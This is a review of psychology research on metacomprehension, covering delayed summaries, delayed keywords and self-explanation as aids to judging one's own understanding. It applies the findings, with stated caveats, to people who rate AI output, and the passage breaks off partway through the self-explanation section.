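# Delayed Summaries and Self-Explanation as Aids to Judging One's Own Understanding, and Their Use by Raters of AI Output

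## How readers' judgments of their own understanding are measured

In psychology, metacomprehension is readers' sense, during and after reading, of how well they have understood a text. Since the mid-1980s researchers have compared that sense with readers' test results, and the two have usually matched poorly. Hoffmann (2021), in *Self-regulated learning*, introduces the subject with a familiar experience in which someone finishes a text sure of having understood it, then tries to explain it to a friend and cannot.

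People who check the work of AI systems rely on the same sense. A rater is a person who scores, compares or approves the output of such a system. Say an AI system has written a thirty-page report on whether a hospital should change its drug supplier. A rater reads it, feels that it was clear, and approves it. How far should anyone trust that feeling? And would it be a better guide if the rater had first put the report away and written a summary of it? Nobody appears to have run that experiment with raters. The answer has to come from neighbouring work, most of it on students who read textbook passages, with a step of inference wherever their situation differs from the rater's. (One difference is large enough to mention at once: a rater can understand a report perfectly well and still miss its errors.)

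### The standard experiment

The basic design has barely changed in forty years. Participants read several texts, rate how well they understood each, and take a test on each. The researcher then checks whether the ratings match the test results. Maki and Berry used this design in 1984, and Glenberg and Epstein used it with 15 texts in 1985.

For a recent and fairly complete example, take Wiley, George and Griffin (2025), in *Benefits from sketching for improving comprehension monitoring from illustrated texts*. They gave 220 students six excerpts from a geoscience textbook, each about 950 words long, on topics such as cave formation, coal formation and El Niño. After each excerpt the student predicted how many of five questions about it they would get right. Once they had read all six, they took the six tests, without a time limit and without the texts. (The researchers also varied whether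 the excerpts had illustrations and whether the students sketched while reading.)

One of the El Niño questions asks which weather pattern suits anchovies best, given that they are cold-water fish that live near the surface off Peru and Ecuador. The excerpt never mentions anchovies, so a student has to combine information about upwelling, water temperature, air pressure and rain from separate parts of the text.

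To check whether the questions were too hard, the researchers had five people answer them with the texts in front of them. They got 92% right, so the excerpts contained what a reader needed. The students in the main study, who worked from memory, averaged between 33% and 42% depending on the condition. A guess on a four-option question like the anchovy one has a 25% chance of being right.

Raters can usually scroll back through the report, which makes their task easier. But they seldom take a test afterwards, so they may never learn that they were wrong to think they had understood it.

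### Three levels of memory for a text

What the test should ask depends on what "understanding" means. Here the field leans on Walter Kintsch, a psychologist whose theory of comprehension describes memory for a text at three levels. Wiley, Griffin and Thiede (2005), in *Putting the Comprehension in Metacomprehension*, argued that research on monitoring had paid too little attention to these levels, and used a text about blood flow through the heart to explain the highest of them. A two-sentence passage on the same subject is enough to show all three:

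> The valve between the upper and lower chambers of the heart lets blood pass only downward. When the lower chamber contracts, the valve shuts and the blood leaves through the artery.

The **surface** level is memory for the exact words. A reader who has it knows that the passage had "contracts" and not "squeezes".

The **textbase** is memory for the meaning of a text's statements, without their exact wording or the inferences that connect them. A reader who has it can report that the valve shuts when the lower chamber contracts.

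The **situation model** is the reader's mental picture of what the passage describes, combined with what the reader already knew. Here it is a picture of a working pump. The passage contains nothing about disease or leaks, but a reader with this picture can work out that if disease keeps the valve from closing fully, some blood will flow back up at each beat and less will reach the artery.

A test of understanding needs questions that require inferences. A reader can answer "When does the valve shut?" by repeating a sentence from the passage, without knowing why a heart needs a valve. To answer a question about a leaking valve, the reader has to understand how the heart pumps blood. The questions should also be ones that people can't answer without reading the passage, because otherwise they measure what people knew beforehand.

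Wiley and colleagues also caution that remembering a text and understanding it do not necessarily go together. The conditions that improve one often differ from those that improve the other. If a study using recall questions finds that a technique makes readers' judgments more accurate, the technique may only have helped them judge their memory. It could even have made their judgments of understanding worse.

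The choice of text also matters. A list of unconnected facts leaves little to infer, so remembering it is nearly the same as understanding it. Wiley and colleagues examined fourteen of the one-paragraph texts that Glenberg and Epstein had introduced and that a large share of later studies reused. They found that only six had a mainly explanatory structure (five causal processes and one logical argument). Five others gave a principle, usually with an example, and the remaining three argued about values.

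One of the value-laden texts opposed capital punishment on the ground that nobody can correct or compensate for a wrongful execution. The test item was a true-or-false statement about surgical amputation, and the "correct" response depended on accepting that an artificial limb compensates for a lost one. A reader who followed the argument completely but disagreed about artificial limbs could be marked wrong, so the item measured agreement as well as understanding. A test of raters' understanding of AI output would have the same problem, since much of that output consists of recommendations.

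### Cues

Readers cannot inspect their situation model directly. According to the prevailing theory, which Asher Koriat developed for judgments of memory, they infer its quality from cues, which are any signs they use to judge how well they have understood. Griffin, Wiley and Thiede (2019), in *The Effects of Comprehension-Test Expectancies on Metacomprehension Accuracy*, attribute poor judgments to poor cues. Interest in the topic, familiarity with it, text length, font size and confidence in one's own ability are all weak cues, because they reflect little or nothing of what happened during reading. The number of details a reader recalls right after reading is a better sign of memory than of understanding. Better cues arise when a reader builds or uses the situation model, such as a sense that one's explanation is coherent, ease in summarizing the text some time later, or confusion when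 a conclusion does not seem to follow. Readers do not use these cues by default. In one of the experiments by Griffin and colleagues, readers who had been told nothing about the kind of test to expect made judgments that predicted their results on memory questions better than their results on inference questions. Those readers may have been judging something real, but not what inference questions measure. Polished AI prose probably makes judgments of understanding worse, since it reads easily whether or not the reader could reconstruct the argument, but that is a guess from the theory.

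### Relative accuracy, absolute accuracy and bias

Monitoring accuracy is how closely readers' judgments of their own understanding match their results on a comprehension test. Researchers measure this match in several ways, and the differences matter for the rest of this report.

Imagine one reader, six texts, and a seven-question test on each. The rating is the number of questions the reader expects to get right.

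| Text | Rating | Score | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 | 3 | +3 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 2 | +3 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| F | 2 | 1 | +1 |

**Bias** is the expected score minus the obtained score, so a positive value means overconfidence. The differences add up to 7 over six texts, so this reader overestimated their score by an average of about 1.2 questions per text.

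**Absolute accuracy** is the gap with its sign dropped, so a smaller number is better. Here it is also 1.2, because none of the gaps is negative.

**Relative accuracy** is how well the reader ranks the texts from best to worst understood. It is traditionally measured with gamma, a rank correlation from -1 to +1. Gamma is based on comparing the texts two at a time, so six texts make 15 pairs. A pair is concordant if the text with the higher rating also has the higher score, and discordant if that text has the lower score. Pairs with equal ratings or equal scores are excluded.

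In the example, A and B form a discordant pair: the reader rated A higher but scored better on B. The other discordant pairs are A with D, C with D, and C with E. Two pairs are ties (A and E have the same score, B and C the same rating). The remaining nine are concordant. So

gamma = (concordant - discordant) / (concordant + discordant) = (9 - 4) / (9 + 4) = 5/13 = .38

The reader's ratings were in the correct order for 9 of the 13 pairs that count, or 69%. Random guessing would order about half of them correctly, which corresponds to a gamma of 0.

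If every rating were one point higher, at 7, 6, 6, 5, 4 and 3, the order of the ratings would not change, so gamma would stay at .38. Overconfidence would rise from 1.2 questions per text to 2.2.

If every rating is instead lowered by one point, the ratings become 5, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the gaps become +2, -1, +2, -1, -1 and 0. Bias falls almost to zero (0.2 questions per text), while gamma stays at .38. The average size of the gap is still 1.2, as it was for the original ratings, because overestimates and underestimates cancel in the bias but not in the average size of the gap. A reader can therefore look well calibrated on average while misjudging most of the texts.

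Many recent studies use the ordinary Pearson correlation instead of gamma, because predictions and scores on a scale from 0 to 5 carry more information than their order alone. For the six texts above, Pearson's r is .48 and gamma is .38, so figures from different studies can be compared only roughly. One answer can also change a single reader's result considerably. If the reader had answered one more question correctly on text E, gamma would have dropped from .38 to .23. Researchers therefore average over many readers. Relative accuracy cannot be computed for someone who gives every text the same rating, because every pair is a tie. For this reason, and because of missing data, Wiley and colleagues had to leave 32 of their 220 geoscience students out of the analysis. Researchers would have the same problem with raters who approve nearly everything.

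Most of the research reports relative accuracy. An advantage of this measure is that it does not depend on how high a reader's ratings or scores are overall, so a student's general level of confidence neither raises nor lowers it. It also fits a student's practical problem of deciding what to reread.

Raters sometimes face the same problem. A rater with ten reports to check and time to reread three benefits from knowing which three they understood least. To sign off on a single report, however, the rater has to decide whether their level of understanding is good enough. A rater could perfectly rank ten reports by how well they understood them and still approve all ten without understanding any well enough. Better relative accuracy would therefore not by itself show that raters would make better sign-off decisions. The two measures differed in the geoscience study, where sketching was associated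 with better relative accuracy but made no significant difference to overconfidence.

### How accurate readers are without help

The best single estimate comes from Prinz, Golke and Wittwer (2020), in *How accurately can learners discriminate their comprehension of texts*. They pooled 145 independent groups of readers from 94 studies and found an average correlation of .24 (95% confidence interval .21 to .26). The interval describes the uncertainty in the average, not the spread between studies. Accuracy varied with readers' level of education, whether they had practice texts, when they made their predictions, and the format of the questions.

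Griffin and colleagues cite several earlier reviews with slightly higher averages, around .27, and Maki reported the same value in 1998 across 25 studies from her own laboratory. The gap between .24 and .27 is too small to matter here. If these values are treated as gammas, the text a reader rates higher is the better understood one in about 62 to 64 of every 100 pairs without ties. The conversion is rough because the literature mixes gammas and Pearson correlations, but it suggests that readers' judgments are only modestly better than chance.

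Newer studies have not changed the estimate much. In the meta-analysis *Mind the Gap Between Comprehension and Metacomprehension*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) call learners "strikingly poor" at monitoring their comprehension of texts. *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval* (2026) puts mean gammas at about .25 to .27.

People can judge some other kinds of learning more accurately. For pairs of words, Nelson and Dunlosky found in 1991 that predictions and test results can correlate at .93 under favourable conditions. This is probably because a learner can try to recall the second word of a pair, which is what the test will require. A reader who has finished a chapter can't rehearse the test in this way, because any number of questions could come up.

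Poor tests may make readers look worse at judging their understanding than they are, as Wiley and colleagues suggested in 2005, but the tests can't account for all of the inaccuracy. The geoscience students of 2025 took tests built around inferences, had practised on two sample questions, and knew what kind of question to expect. Their mean correlation was still only .19, even including the students who sketched, who did better than the rest. Every condition also showed some overconfidence. The students who read without illustrations and without sketching expected to get 54% of the questions right and got 41%.

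The .19 may be low partly because the six excerpts came from one textbook. Most studies use texts on unrelated topics, but Wiley and colleagues cite a growing number of studies in which texts from a single course or textbook gave correlations close to zero. Readers seem to have trouble distinguishing how well they understood each text when the topics overlap. If so, .24 or .27 is probably too high an estimate for raters who compare several AI answers to the same prompt, since those answers overlap far more than two chapters on geology. This is an extrapolation, because no raters took part in these studies.

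The geoscience study also provides some evidence about cues, because the researchers asked the students after the tests what they had considered when predicting their scores. Of the 188 students with analysable data, 85 gave answers such as interest, familiarity or how much they remembered, and their relative accuracy averaged .11. The other 103 mentioned cues such as being able to explain the topic or connect its ideas, and they averaged .25. The theory predicts this difference, but the comparison is a weak test of it. The students chose their own cues and recalled them only afterwards, and those who sketched were both more accurate and more likely to report the better cues. A stronger test would randomly assign readers to a task that produces good cues and then see whether their judgments improve.

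## Laboratory experiments on summaries and keywords written after a delay

Two papers from 2003 reported experiments of this kind. In *Summarizing can improve metacomprehension accuracy*, Thiede and Anderson (2003) had college students read a series of texts. One group summarized each text immediately after reading it, a second group delayed their summaries until they had read all the texts, and a third group wrote no summaries. All the students then rated how well they had understood each text and took a test on it.

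In both of Thiede and Anderson's experiments, the delayed-summary group's ratings matched their test results far better than the other two groups' ratings did. The students who summarized immediately did the same task on the same texts, but it helped them much less.

Thiede, Griffin and colleagues (2010) report in *Poor Metacomprehension Accuracy as a Result of Inappropriate Cue Use* that the delayed task raised accuracy from .27 to .60 in the two 2003 papers. If these are gammas, readers without the delayed task order about 64 of every 100 pairs of texts correctly, and readers with it about 80. That is a large change for a field where most attempts to improve accuracy had failed.

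### Five keywords and a second reading

The other paper used a much shorter task and also examined whether more accurate judgments help people learn. Researchers had long assumed that they do, usually on the basis of a discrepancy-reduction model, in which learners set a target, keep checking their progress towards it, and stop studying when they think they have reached it. Under this model, learners who misjudge their progress will stop too early or study longer than they need to.

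The evidence for this was thin, however. Begg, Martin and Needham had concluded in 1992 that monitoring one's memory contributes nothing valuable to memory. Thiede, Anderson and Therriault (2003), in *Accuracy of Metacognitive Monitoring Affects Learning of Texts*, pointed out that this was not a fair test. Begg and his colleagues had fixed the study time for every item, so participants who knew what they hadn't learned could not act on that judgment.

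The researchers assigned 66 students at the University of Illinois at Chicago to three groups of 22. Everyone read six encyclopedia texts of roughly 1,100 to 1,600 words, on subjects such as stress, intelligence tests, alcohol and sleep, and naval warfare in the Second World War. The delayed-keyword group read all six texts before writing any keywords. The computer then displayed each title in turn, and the students wrote five keywords that captured the essence of that text. The instructions gave "iceberg" and "shipwreck" as examples for a text on the Titanic, and the students got no other training. The immediate-keyword group wrote five keywords straight after each text. The third group wrote none.

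From there on, all three groups did the same things in the same order:

1. They rated their understanding of each text from 1 to 7, with only the title on the screen.
2. They answered six questions on each text, three about details and three that required inferences.
3. They learned their total score, but not their score on any particular text.
4. They chose which texts to reread, anywhere from none to all six, and reread them.
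5. They took a second test of twelve questions per text. Half of the questions were new.

The ratings predicted the first test to some degree in every group, and best in the delayed-keyword group. Later publications give slightly different figures for the keyword effect. *Monitoring and regulation of learning in medical education*, a review, gives .71 with keywords and .25 without, while *Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension* gives about .70 and .27. The original analysis of variance had an F of 4.07 and an error variance of 0.26, which implies a gap of roughly .38 between the delayed-keyword group and the other two, if those two were equal. The improvement therefore seems to be around .4, though this is quite uncertain because each group had only 22 people.

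The three groups scored about the same on the first test. Writing keywords had given the delayed-keyword group a better idea of which texts they had understood, without improving their understanding of the texts.

The groups then differed in how consistently they chose to reread the texts they had rated low. Thiede and colleagues computed a second gamma for each reader, between the ratings and the choice to reread. A negative value means that the reader tended to pick low-rated texts. The average was -.79 in the delayed-keyword group, -.35 in the immediate-keyword group and -.36 in the group without keywords. When a delayed-keyword reader chose one text and left another, the chosen text had the lower rating about 90% of the time (ignoring ties), compared with about 68% in the other groups. The groups did not differ reliably in how many texts they reread, an average of between two and three.

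The scores on the chosen and unchosen texts show how well those choices worked:

| Group | Chosen texts, first test | Chosen texts, second test | Unchosen texts, first test | Unchosen texts, second test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delayed keywords | 27% | 71% | 78% | 67% |
| Immediate keywords | 43% | 51% | 49% | 46% |
| No keywords | 44% | 57% | 55% | 60% |

The delayed-keyword readers picked texts on which they had answered fewer than two of six questions correctly, and did not pick texts on which they had answered between four and five correctly. The other readers chose only a little better than chance. They had all just taken a test on every text, so they could use their experience of struggling with the questions as well as their ratings, but that experience doesn't seem to have helped them much.

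After rereading, the delayed-keyword group got 69% of the repeated questions right, compared with 53% for the immediate-keyword group and 56% for the group without keywords. It also did better on the new questions, with 66% right compared with 51% and 55%, so the advantage did not come from remembering the first test.

### Did better choices produce the gain?

Thiede and colleagues interpret these results to mean that delayed keywords made the judgments more accurate, that accurate judgments led to better choices of texts to reread, and that better choices led to more learning. Each step fits the data, but better choices cannot fully explain the additional learning. They explain why the delayed-keyword readers had more to gain from rereading, but not why those readers reached 71% on their chosen texts when the other groups started higher on theirs and reached only 51% and 57%.

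Luck accounts for some of the gain on the reread texts. With six questions per text, a very low score is often partly bad luck, and it will tend to rise on the next test even if nobody rereads the text. A score raised by good luck will tend to fall, which may be why the delayed-keyword group's scores on the texts not chosen for rereading fell from 78% to 67%. But this luck should roughly cancel out over all six texts, and the group's overall score improved.

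The keyword task may also have made rereading more productive. Someone who has just failed to think of five keywords for a text knows that something is missing, and may have some idea what to look for the second time. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of choosing better texts to reread, because the readers who wrote delayed keywords also chose better. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to choose which texts some of the readers reread.

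For raters of AI output, the equal scores on the first test matter as much as the gain on the second. If the result carries over, a rater who writes five keywords about a report will not understand it any better for having done so. They may be more inclined to reopen it, or to withhold approval. A rating procedure that asks for keywords and then forbids a second look would throw away much of the benefit that Thiede and colleagues measured. (This is an inference from students who were trying to learn the texts, which raters usually aren't.)

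### Why a delay might help

One of the seven texts that Thiede and colleagues had prepared was an encyclopedia entry on the Norse settlements of the North Atlantic. It contains many details, such as Eirik the Red, clinker-built ships, the trading vessels called knarrs, and the dates of each settlement. It also describes a chain of causes. Viking ships needed long pieces of good timber for their keels, which the islands didn't have, so settlers in Iceland and Greenland had trouble replacing ships lost at sea. Eventually they had to depend on merchants from the continent, who came less and less reliably.

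Right after reading this story, a reader who understood how its events fit together and one who only took in the sentences can both easily write down five keywords, such as "Eirik", "Greenland", "knarr", "oak" and "chieftains", because people can remember details they have just read without understanding them. Similarly, a reader who understood the entry on stress but not the one on the Norse can easily write five keywords for each, so the exercise does not help them notice that they did not understand the second.

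After an hour and several more texts, readers have forgotten much of the wording and many of the details, but the situation model lasts longer. A reader who connected timber to ships and ships to isolation can start from any part of that story and recall the rest, while a reader who didn't make those connections sees the title and remembers only a few scattered words. Recall is now easy for the texts a reader understood and hard for the ones they didn't, so its difficulty is a useful cue to how well they understood each text.

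Like the delayed keyword task, the test requires the reader to work from what remains in memory some time after reading. Writing keywords after a delay is therefore a small rehearsal for the test, and a reader who does it badly has good reason to expect a low score.

Researchers have explained the fading in two ways. In the keyword paper, Thiede and colleagues attributed it to the difference between short-term and long-term memory. Immediately after reading, a large network of ideas is still active, including some that the text merely called to mind. After a delay, the reader can draw only on long-term memory. By 2010, Thiede and colleagues had adopted an explanation based on Kintsch's levels and his finding that memory for exact wording decays rapidly while the situation model persists. The two explanations overlap a great deal, but the second is more specific, because a detail can also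 survive in long-term memory without being part of a situation model. The keyword experiment could not distinguish between them because its accuracy measure pooled detail questions with inference questions.

A third explanation, the accessibility account, does not involve the situation model. On this account, people judge their understanding by how much comes to mind when they think of a text, without checking whether it is correct or important. Immediately after reading, plenty comes to mind for every text. Later the amounts differ, and they happen to correlate with test scores. If this is right, a delayed summary works by showing readers how much they remember, and the resulting judgments may be poor guides to anything beyond memory. That would be a problem for raters, who need to know whether they followed an argument.

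### The parallel with word pairs

Research on word pairs partly inspired these experiments. Participants in that research study pairs such as "candle" and "river", and later judge how likely they are to recall "river" when they see "candle". Their predictions can be very accurate, but only if they make them after a delay and see just the first word, so that they can test themselves by trying to recall the second. The delay brings no such benefit if both words are on the screen.

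A rater who summarizes an AI system's report with the report still open is in a similar position to someone looking at both words of a pair. They can write a good summary by picking out sentences, while learning very little about how well they understand the report. This conclusion rests on the theory and the analogy with word pairs, since no experiment in this section had readers summarize with the text in view.

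Closing a report and judging it later does not seem to be enough for texts. Wiley and colleagues cite one earlier experiment in which delaying the judgment helped, and another, by Maki in 1998, in which delayed ratings of comprehension were less accurate than immediate ones. In the 2003 study, control readers, who wrote no keywords, rated all six texts from the titles alone after reading the last one. They were still much less accurate than readers who had written keywords after a delay.

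One reason may be that a title like "Norse Settlements" is a weaker prompt than the first word of a pair. It has no single right answer, so people can easily feel they know the subject without trying to recall it. Some researchers suspect that even with word pairs, people often make delayed judgments without fully trying to recall the answer, a hypothesis Tekin and Roediger (2021) discuss in *The effect of delayed judgments of learning on retention*.

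Hausman and Kubik (2023), in *Delayed Metacomprehension Judgments Do Not Directly Improve Learning from Texts*, had 210 participants study five passages. Some participants judged their learning after a delay, with the passages hidden. Serious attempts at recall usually strengthen memory, so if the judgments had prompted such attempts, these participants should have understood more a week later. They didn't, even when Hausman and Kubik had told them to recall the passages silently first. The study measured learning, so it provides only indirect evidence about the accuracy of judgments, but it suggests that telling people to think back over a text is a poor substitute for having them write something down.

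Spellman and Bjork proposed another explanation of the word-pair results in 1992. Recalling a word strengthens the memory of it. When people try to recall "river" and succeed, they give the pair a high rating and also become more likely to get it right on the test. When they fail, they give it a low rating and get no extra practice. The ratings then match the test better, even though people have gained no insight into their memory. This objection has some experimental support for word pairs. If the experimenter briefly shows every pair again after the judgment, so that the forgotten ones get practice too, the advantage of the delayed judgment can disappear.

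Writing keywords could have the same effect, strengthening a reader's memory of the texts they already remember well and doing nothing for the rest. If that were the main cause, the practice should have raised the delayed-keyword group's average on the first test, but the groups' averages did not differ reliably. With 22 readers per group, a modest increase could have gone undetected, so this evidence weakens the objection but does not rule it out.

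### Which interval matters

The 2003 experiments were flawed because the delayed and immediate groups differed in more than the time between reading a text and writing about it.

In the keyword experiment, a reader in the immediate group wrote keywords for the first text, then read five more texts and wrote keywords for each, and only then rated the first one. A reader in the delayed group wrote all thirty keywords in one stretch and gave the ratings right afterwards. The delayed group may have done better because the keyword task was fresher in memory when they made their ratings, or because writing about six texts in a row made the texts easier to compare.

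Thiede, Dunlosky and colleagues (2005), in *Understanding the Delayed-Keyword Effect on Metacomprehension Accuracy*, ran four experiments on the effect. The first two separated three intervals: from reading to keywords, from one set of keywords to the next, and from keywords to ratings of understanding. Only the interval between reading and keywords was critical to making the ratings more accurate. This fits the idea that memory of the text has to change in some way before the keyword task becomes informative. If the result holds outside the laboratory, a rater would not have to summarize a whole batch of reports in one sitting, or rate each report immediately after summarizing it.

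The third and fourth experiments examined the task. Thiede and colleagues found that some delayed tasks did not improve accuracy, and they concluded that readers need to generate something from memory to get useful cues. A delay was therefore necessary but not sufficient in these experiments, which agrees with the poor results of simply postponing the judgment.

It is a little surprising that listing five keywords is enough to help readers judge their own understanding. In their 2010 paper, Thiede and colleagues concede that the task could seem like a simple exercise in recalling words, but they argue that it draws on different kinds of memory at different times. Immediately after reading, people can list keywords from their memory of the wording. Later, they have to rely on whatever understanding they have left.

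FORRT's *Understanding the Delayed-Keyword Effect on Metacomprehension Accuracy*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists one successful replication of the keyword effect by researchers outside the original group. In that study, delayed keywords improved relative accuracy but did not reduce bias. Ma, however, did not find the expected effect of delayed summaries in a master's thesis with 75 undergraduates.

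### Gist and details

The accessibility account and the situation-model account both predict that delayed summaries will help, but they differ on what readers base their ratings on. If accessibility is the whole explanation, ratings should depend on how much a reader recalls, regardless of content. If readers are drawing on their situation model, ratings should depend more on the main ideas and their connections than on the details.

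Anderson and Thiede (2008), in *Why Do Delayed Summaries Improve Metacomprehension Accuracy?*, compared the two accounts with 87 college students. As before, summaries improved accuracy only when the students wrote them after a delay. Students who had summarized after a delay also seemed to base their ratings more on the gist of a text, while those who had summarized immediately seemed to rely more on its details. Because the delayed group was also more accurate, Anderson and Thiede took this as support for the situation-model account.

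This evidence is helpful but not decisive. Anderson and Thiede controlled when students wrote their summaries, but they did not control whether students based their ratings on gist or on details, and had to infer it. Delay could therefore have caused both the shift towards gist and the gain in accuracy without one leading to the other. In 2010, Thiede and colleagues similarly described the existing evidence for a change of cues as indirect, and then asked readers which cues they had used.

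### What readers say they relied on

The 2010 experiment had a stronger design than the 2003 keyword experiment in one respect, because every student took part in all three conditions, in separate sessions about five days apart on average. In each session, students read five texts of 600 to 800 words and either wrote no summaries, summarized each text immediately, or summarized all five after reading the last. They then rated their understanding and answered ten multiple-choice questions per text. All the questions required inference or application, so the results reflect understanding more than those of the keyword experiment do.

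Of the 142 students who began, 106 provided complete data. Of these, 74 came from an introductory psychology course and 32 from a remedial reading course that the university required because of their low scores on the ACT, an American college admissions test. Thiede and colleagues call the first group typical readers and the second at-risk readers.

Delayed summaries improved the accuracy of ratings in both groups, with a gamma of about .60 for typical readers and about .45 for at-risk readers. Immediate summaries were no better than none, and they may have done some harm, since typical readers scored lower on the test after writing them than in either of the other conditions. Typical readers scored no higher on the test after delayed summaries than without summaries, which is a second piece of evidence against the idea that the ratings became more accurate only because writing had strengthened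 memory for some of the texts.

Students rated their understanding somewhat higher when they wrote no summary than when they wrote one, whether immediately or after a delay. Writing a summary apparently made them a little less confident, but it did not make the immediate summarizers any better at ranking the texts. It is hard to say whether the lower ratings were justified, because a rating of 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 doesn't correspond to any particular test score.

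After the ratings, and before the test, the students explained in their own words how they had decided on them. Thiede and colleagues sorted the answers into four broad types:

- **Surface cues** were features of the text, such as its length, its vocabulary or how hard it was to read.
- **Reader cues** were interest in the topic or prior knowledge of it.
- **Memory cues** were how much the student could recall or restate.
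- **Comprehension cues** were whether the student understood the text or could explain it to someone else.

In the baseline data, accuracy differed greatly depending on which cues students mentioned. Those who mentioned only surface cues had a mean gamma of -.03, so their ratings were useless for telling one text from another. The mean was .19 for students who mentioned only reader cues and .20 for those who mentioned only memory cues. Students who mentioned only comprehension cues were the rarest type, and they averaged .71 without having written anything.

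There are two reasons to be cautious about these numbers. First, people often don't know what their judgments depend on, as Thiede and colleagues acknowledge, and may name whatever sounds plausible. Second, many students mentioned more than one kind of cue, and the researchers decided how to classify each combination partly by looking at its accuracy in the baseline data. For instance, they put anyone who mentioned a surface cue in the surface category because such students had mostly been inaccurate. Choosing the rule this way exaggerates the differences between categories in those data. It is reassuring that students in the comprehension category were also the most accurate in the immediate-summary and delayed-summary conditions, which the researchers didn't use to choose the rule.

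The most informative comparison involves 30 students who fell into the memory category both times they wrote summaries, meaning that, as far as they could tell, they judged each text by how well they remembered it. Their mean gamma was .25 after immediate summaries and .67 after delayed ones. After the delay, what they remembered was apparently a better sign of what they understood.

This makes the accessibility and situation-model accounts seem more compatible. Most typical readers said they judged their understanding by what they could recall, which largely fits the accessibility account, and the delay seems to have changed what they could recall. If so, raters would not need training in judging their own understanding. They could keep relying on their memory of the report, provided they waited long enough before recalling it. Thirty students are weak evidence for that conclusion, and the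 researchers selected them based on the students' own descriptions of what they had done.

A change in the cues readers used also contributed to the improvement in accuracy. After delayed summaries, typical readers mentioned their interest and prior knowledge less often and their ability to recall the text more often. At-risk readers reported about the same mix of cues in all three conditions, and almost half of them fell into the surface category. Their accuracy still improved, although it remained below that of typical readers.

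Thiede and colleagues concluded that at-risk readers needed a task that directed them more firmly to the connections in a text. In a second experiment, they had such readers draw concept maps, diagrams that link the ideas in a text. Drawing the maps made the readers' judgments more accurate and, unlike writing keywords in the 2003 study, also improved their comprehension.

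## Laboratory experiments on self-explanation, practice tests and test expectations

A reader who writes a delayed summary has to finish the text, put it away and come back to it later. Self-explanation happens during reading. The reader pauses after a sentence or paragraph, tries to explain it, and can judge their understanding of the whole text as soon as they finish it.

In 2019 Griffin and colleagues reused, almost word for word, an instruction they had first tried in two experiments published in 2008. They told students to explain to themselves what each sentence or paragraph meant and how it mattered to the text as a whole. Students were to ask what a paragraph added, how it related to earlier ones, whether it clarified the main theme, and whether it raised new questions. They also saw a short sample paragraph on another topic, with comments a reader might make about it, but got no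 other training in how to explain.

One of the texts in the 2008 experiments was about ice ages. Here are three of its points, shortened and reworded:

> During the last ice age, the air contained less carbon dioxide. Glaciers held so much frozen water that the sea was far lower. Carbon dioxide keeps heat from escaping into space.

A poor explanation would be "So there was less carbon dioxide, the sea was lower, and carbon dioxide keeps heat in." This only repeats the passage. A better one would be "With less carbon dioxide, more heat escapes, so it gets colder. Then more water stays frozen on land, and less of it is in the sea."

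One statement on the test was that more carbon dioxide in the air leads to higher sea levels. The passage above doesn't include it, but the second reader has nearly worked it out already, while the first will probably have to guess.

A third reader might try to connect carbon dioxide with the sea and fail, which would be a good reason to give the text a low rating.

Self-explanation therefore shouldn't need a delay, because a reader who explains a text is already working on the situation model and doesn't have to wait for the wording to fade. But the first reader's answer suggests that the method can fail when someone mistakes repeating the text for explaining it, since that person will find the task easy every time.

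### Rereading, and explaining while rereading

The 2008 experiments were based on the idea that readers have to follow a text and monitor how well they understand it at the same time. Someone who struggles with the sentences, or who can't hold much in mind at once, may have no attention left for monitoring. A second reading should free some attention, because the sentences are easier by then.

Earlier work had suggested that rereading helps people judge their own understanding. In *The rereading effect*, Rawson, Dunlosky and Thiede (2000) had participants read texts either once or twice. In both experiments, the ratings of those who read twice matched their test scores better. Later attempts to replicate this effect did not always succeed.

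In the first of the 2008 experiments, 72 students read four texts of 650 to 900 words, each on a complicated subject such as volcanoes or evolution. After each text they rated their understanding from 1 to 7, then took a true-or-false test of 16 to 20 statements that required inferences about it. Relative accuracy averaged .22 for students who read each text once and .46 for students who read it twice. Rereading improved accuracy only for weaker readers.

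The second experiment added a group that explained the text to themselves during the second reading. The researchers also measured working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while doing something else. For example, students had to remember a series of words while checking simple sums. The 92 students had these averages:

| Group | Relative accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| One reading | .21 |
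| Two readings | .39 |
| Two readings, explaining during the second | .63 |

The difference between one reading and two was not statistically reliable this time. But rereading helped weaker readers, as before, and also students with less working memory. Working memory accounted for about 21% of the variation in accuracy among students who read once and about 1% among those who reread. Self-explanation improved accuracy more than rereading did, regardless of a student's reading skill or working memory.

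An accuracy of .63 is about as high as typical readers reached with delayed summaries. If it were a gamma, it would mean ordering about 82 of every 100 pairs correctly, compared with 70 for the rereaders. But four texts make only six pairs, so the figure for any single student is very unreliable, and each group had only about 30 students. The advantage over rereading is probably real, but its size is much less certain.

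The self-explainers spent about 366 seconds on each text and the rereaders about 320. The extra 46 seconds seem unlikely to explain the .24 gain in average accuracy, because a whole second reading had added only .18.

Self-explanation made no reliable difference to test scores or average ratings. As with delayed keywords, students became better at telling which texts they had understood, without understanding the texts better overall. The researchers concluded that the benefit came from trying to explain, and that the explanations didn't have to be good. This would account for weaker readers benefiting as much as stronger ones, who presumably gave better explanations.

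More forceful prompting may also improve understanding. Griffin and colleagues describe a separate study in which an experimenter worked with students one at a time and explicitly encouraged them to reason through the texts. The students' scores rose substantially on inference questions but not on questions about details.

The 2008 result is also relevant to a rival explanation of why delayed summaries help, which Dunlosky and Nelson call transfer-appropriate monitoring. It holds that people judge well when they have just done something similar to what the test will require. Delayed summaries fit this explanation, since both the summary and the test depend on recalling a text after some time. Self-explanation fits it less well, because explaining a paragraph while reading it is not much like judging a list of statements afterwards. Similarity to the test may help, but it doesn't seem necessary.

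### Whether explaining can use up too much attention

If monitoring competes with reading for attention, explaining should compete with monitoring too. A reader who is busy building an explanation may not notice how badly it is going. Such overload would explain why self-explanation might sometimes fail, and it would matter for raters, whose material is often longer and more technical than an essay on volcanoes.

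The 2008 experiment was an easy test for self-explanation in this respect, because students had already read each text once before explaining it. In the 2019 experiment, students explained the texts while reading them for the first time, and their judgments still became more accurate (figures below). So overload doesn't seem to be a general problem with texts of this length. It could still affect some readers, since the 2019 experiment did not compare students with more and less working memory.

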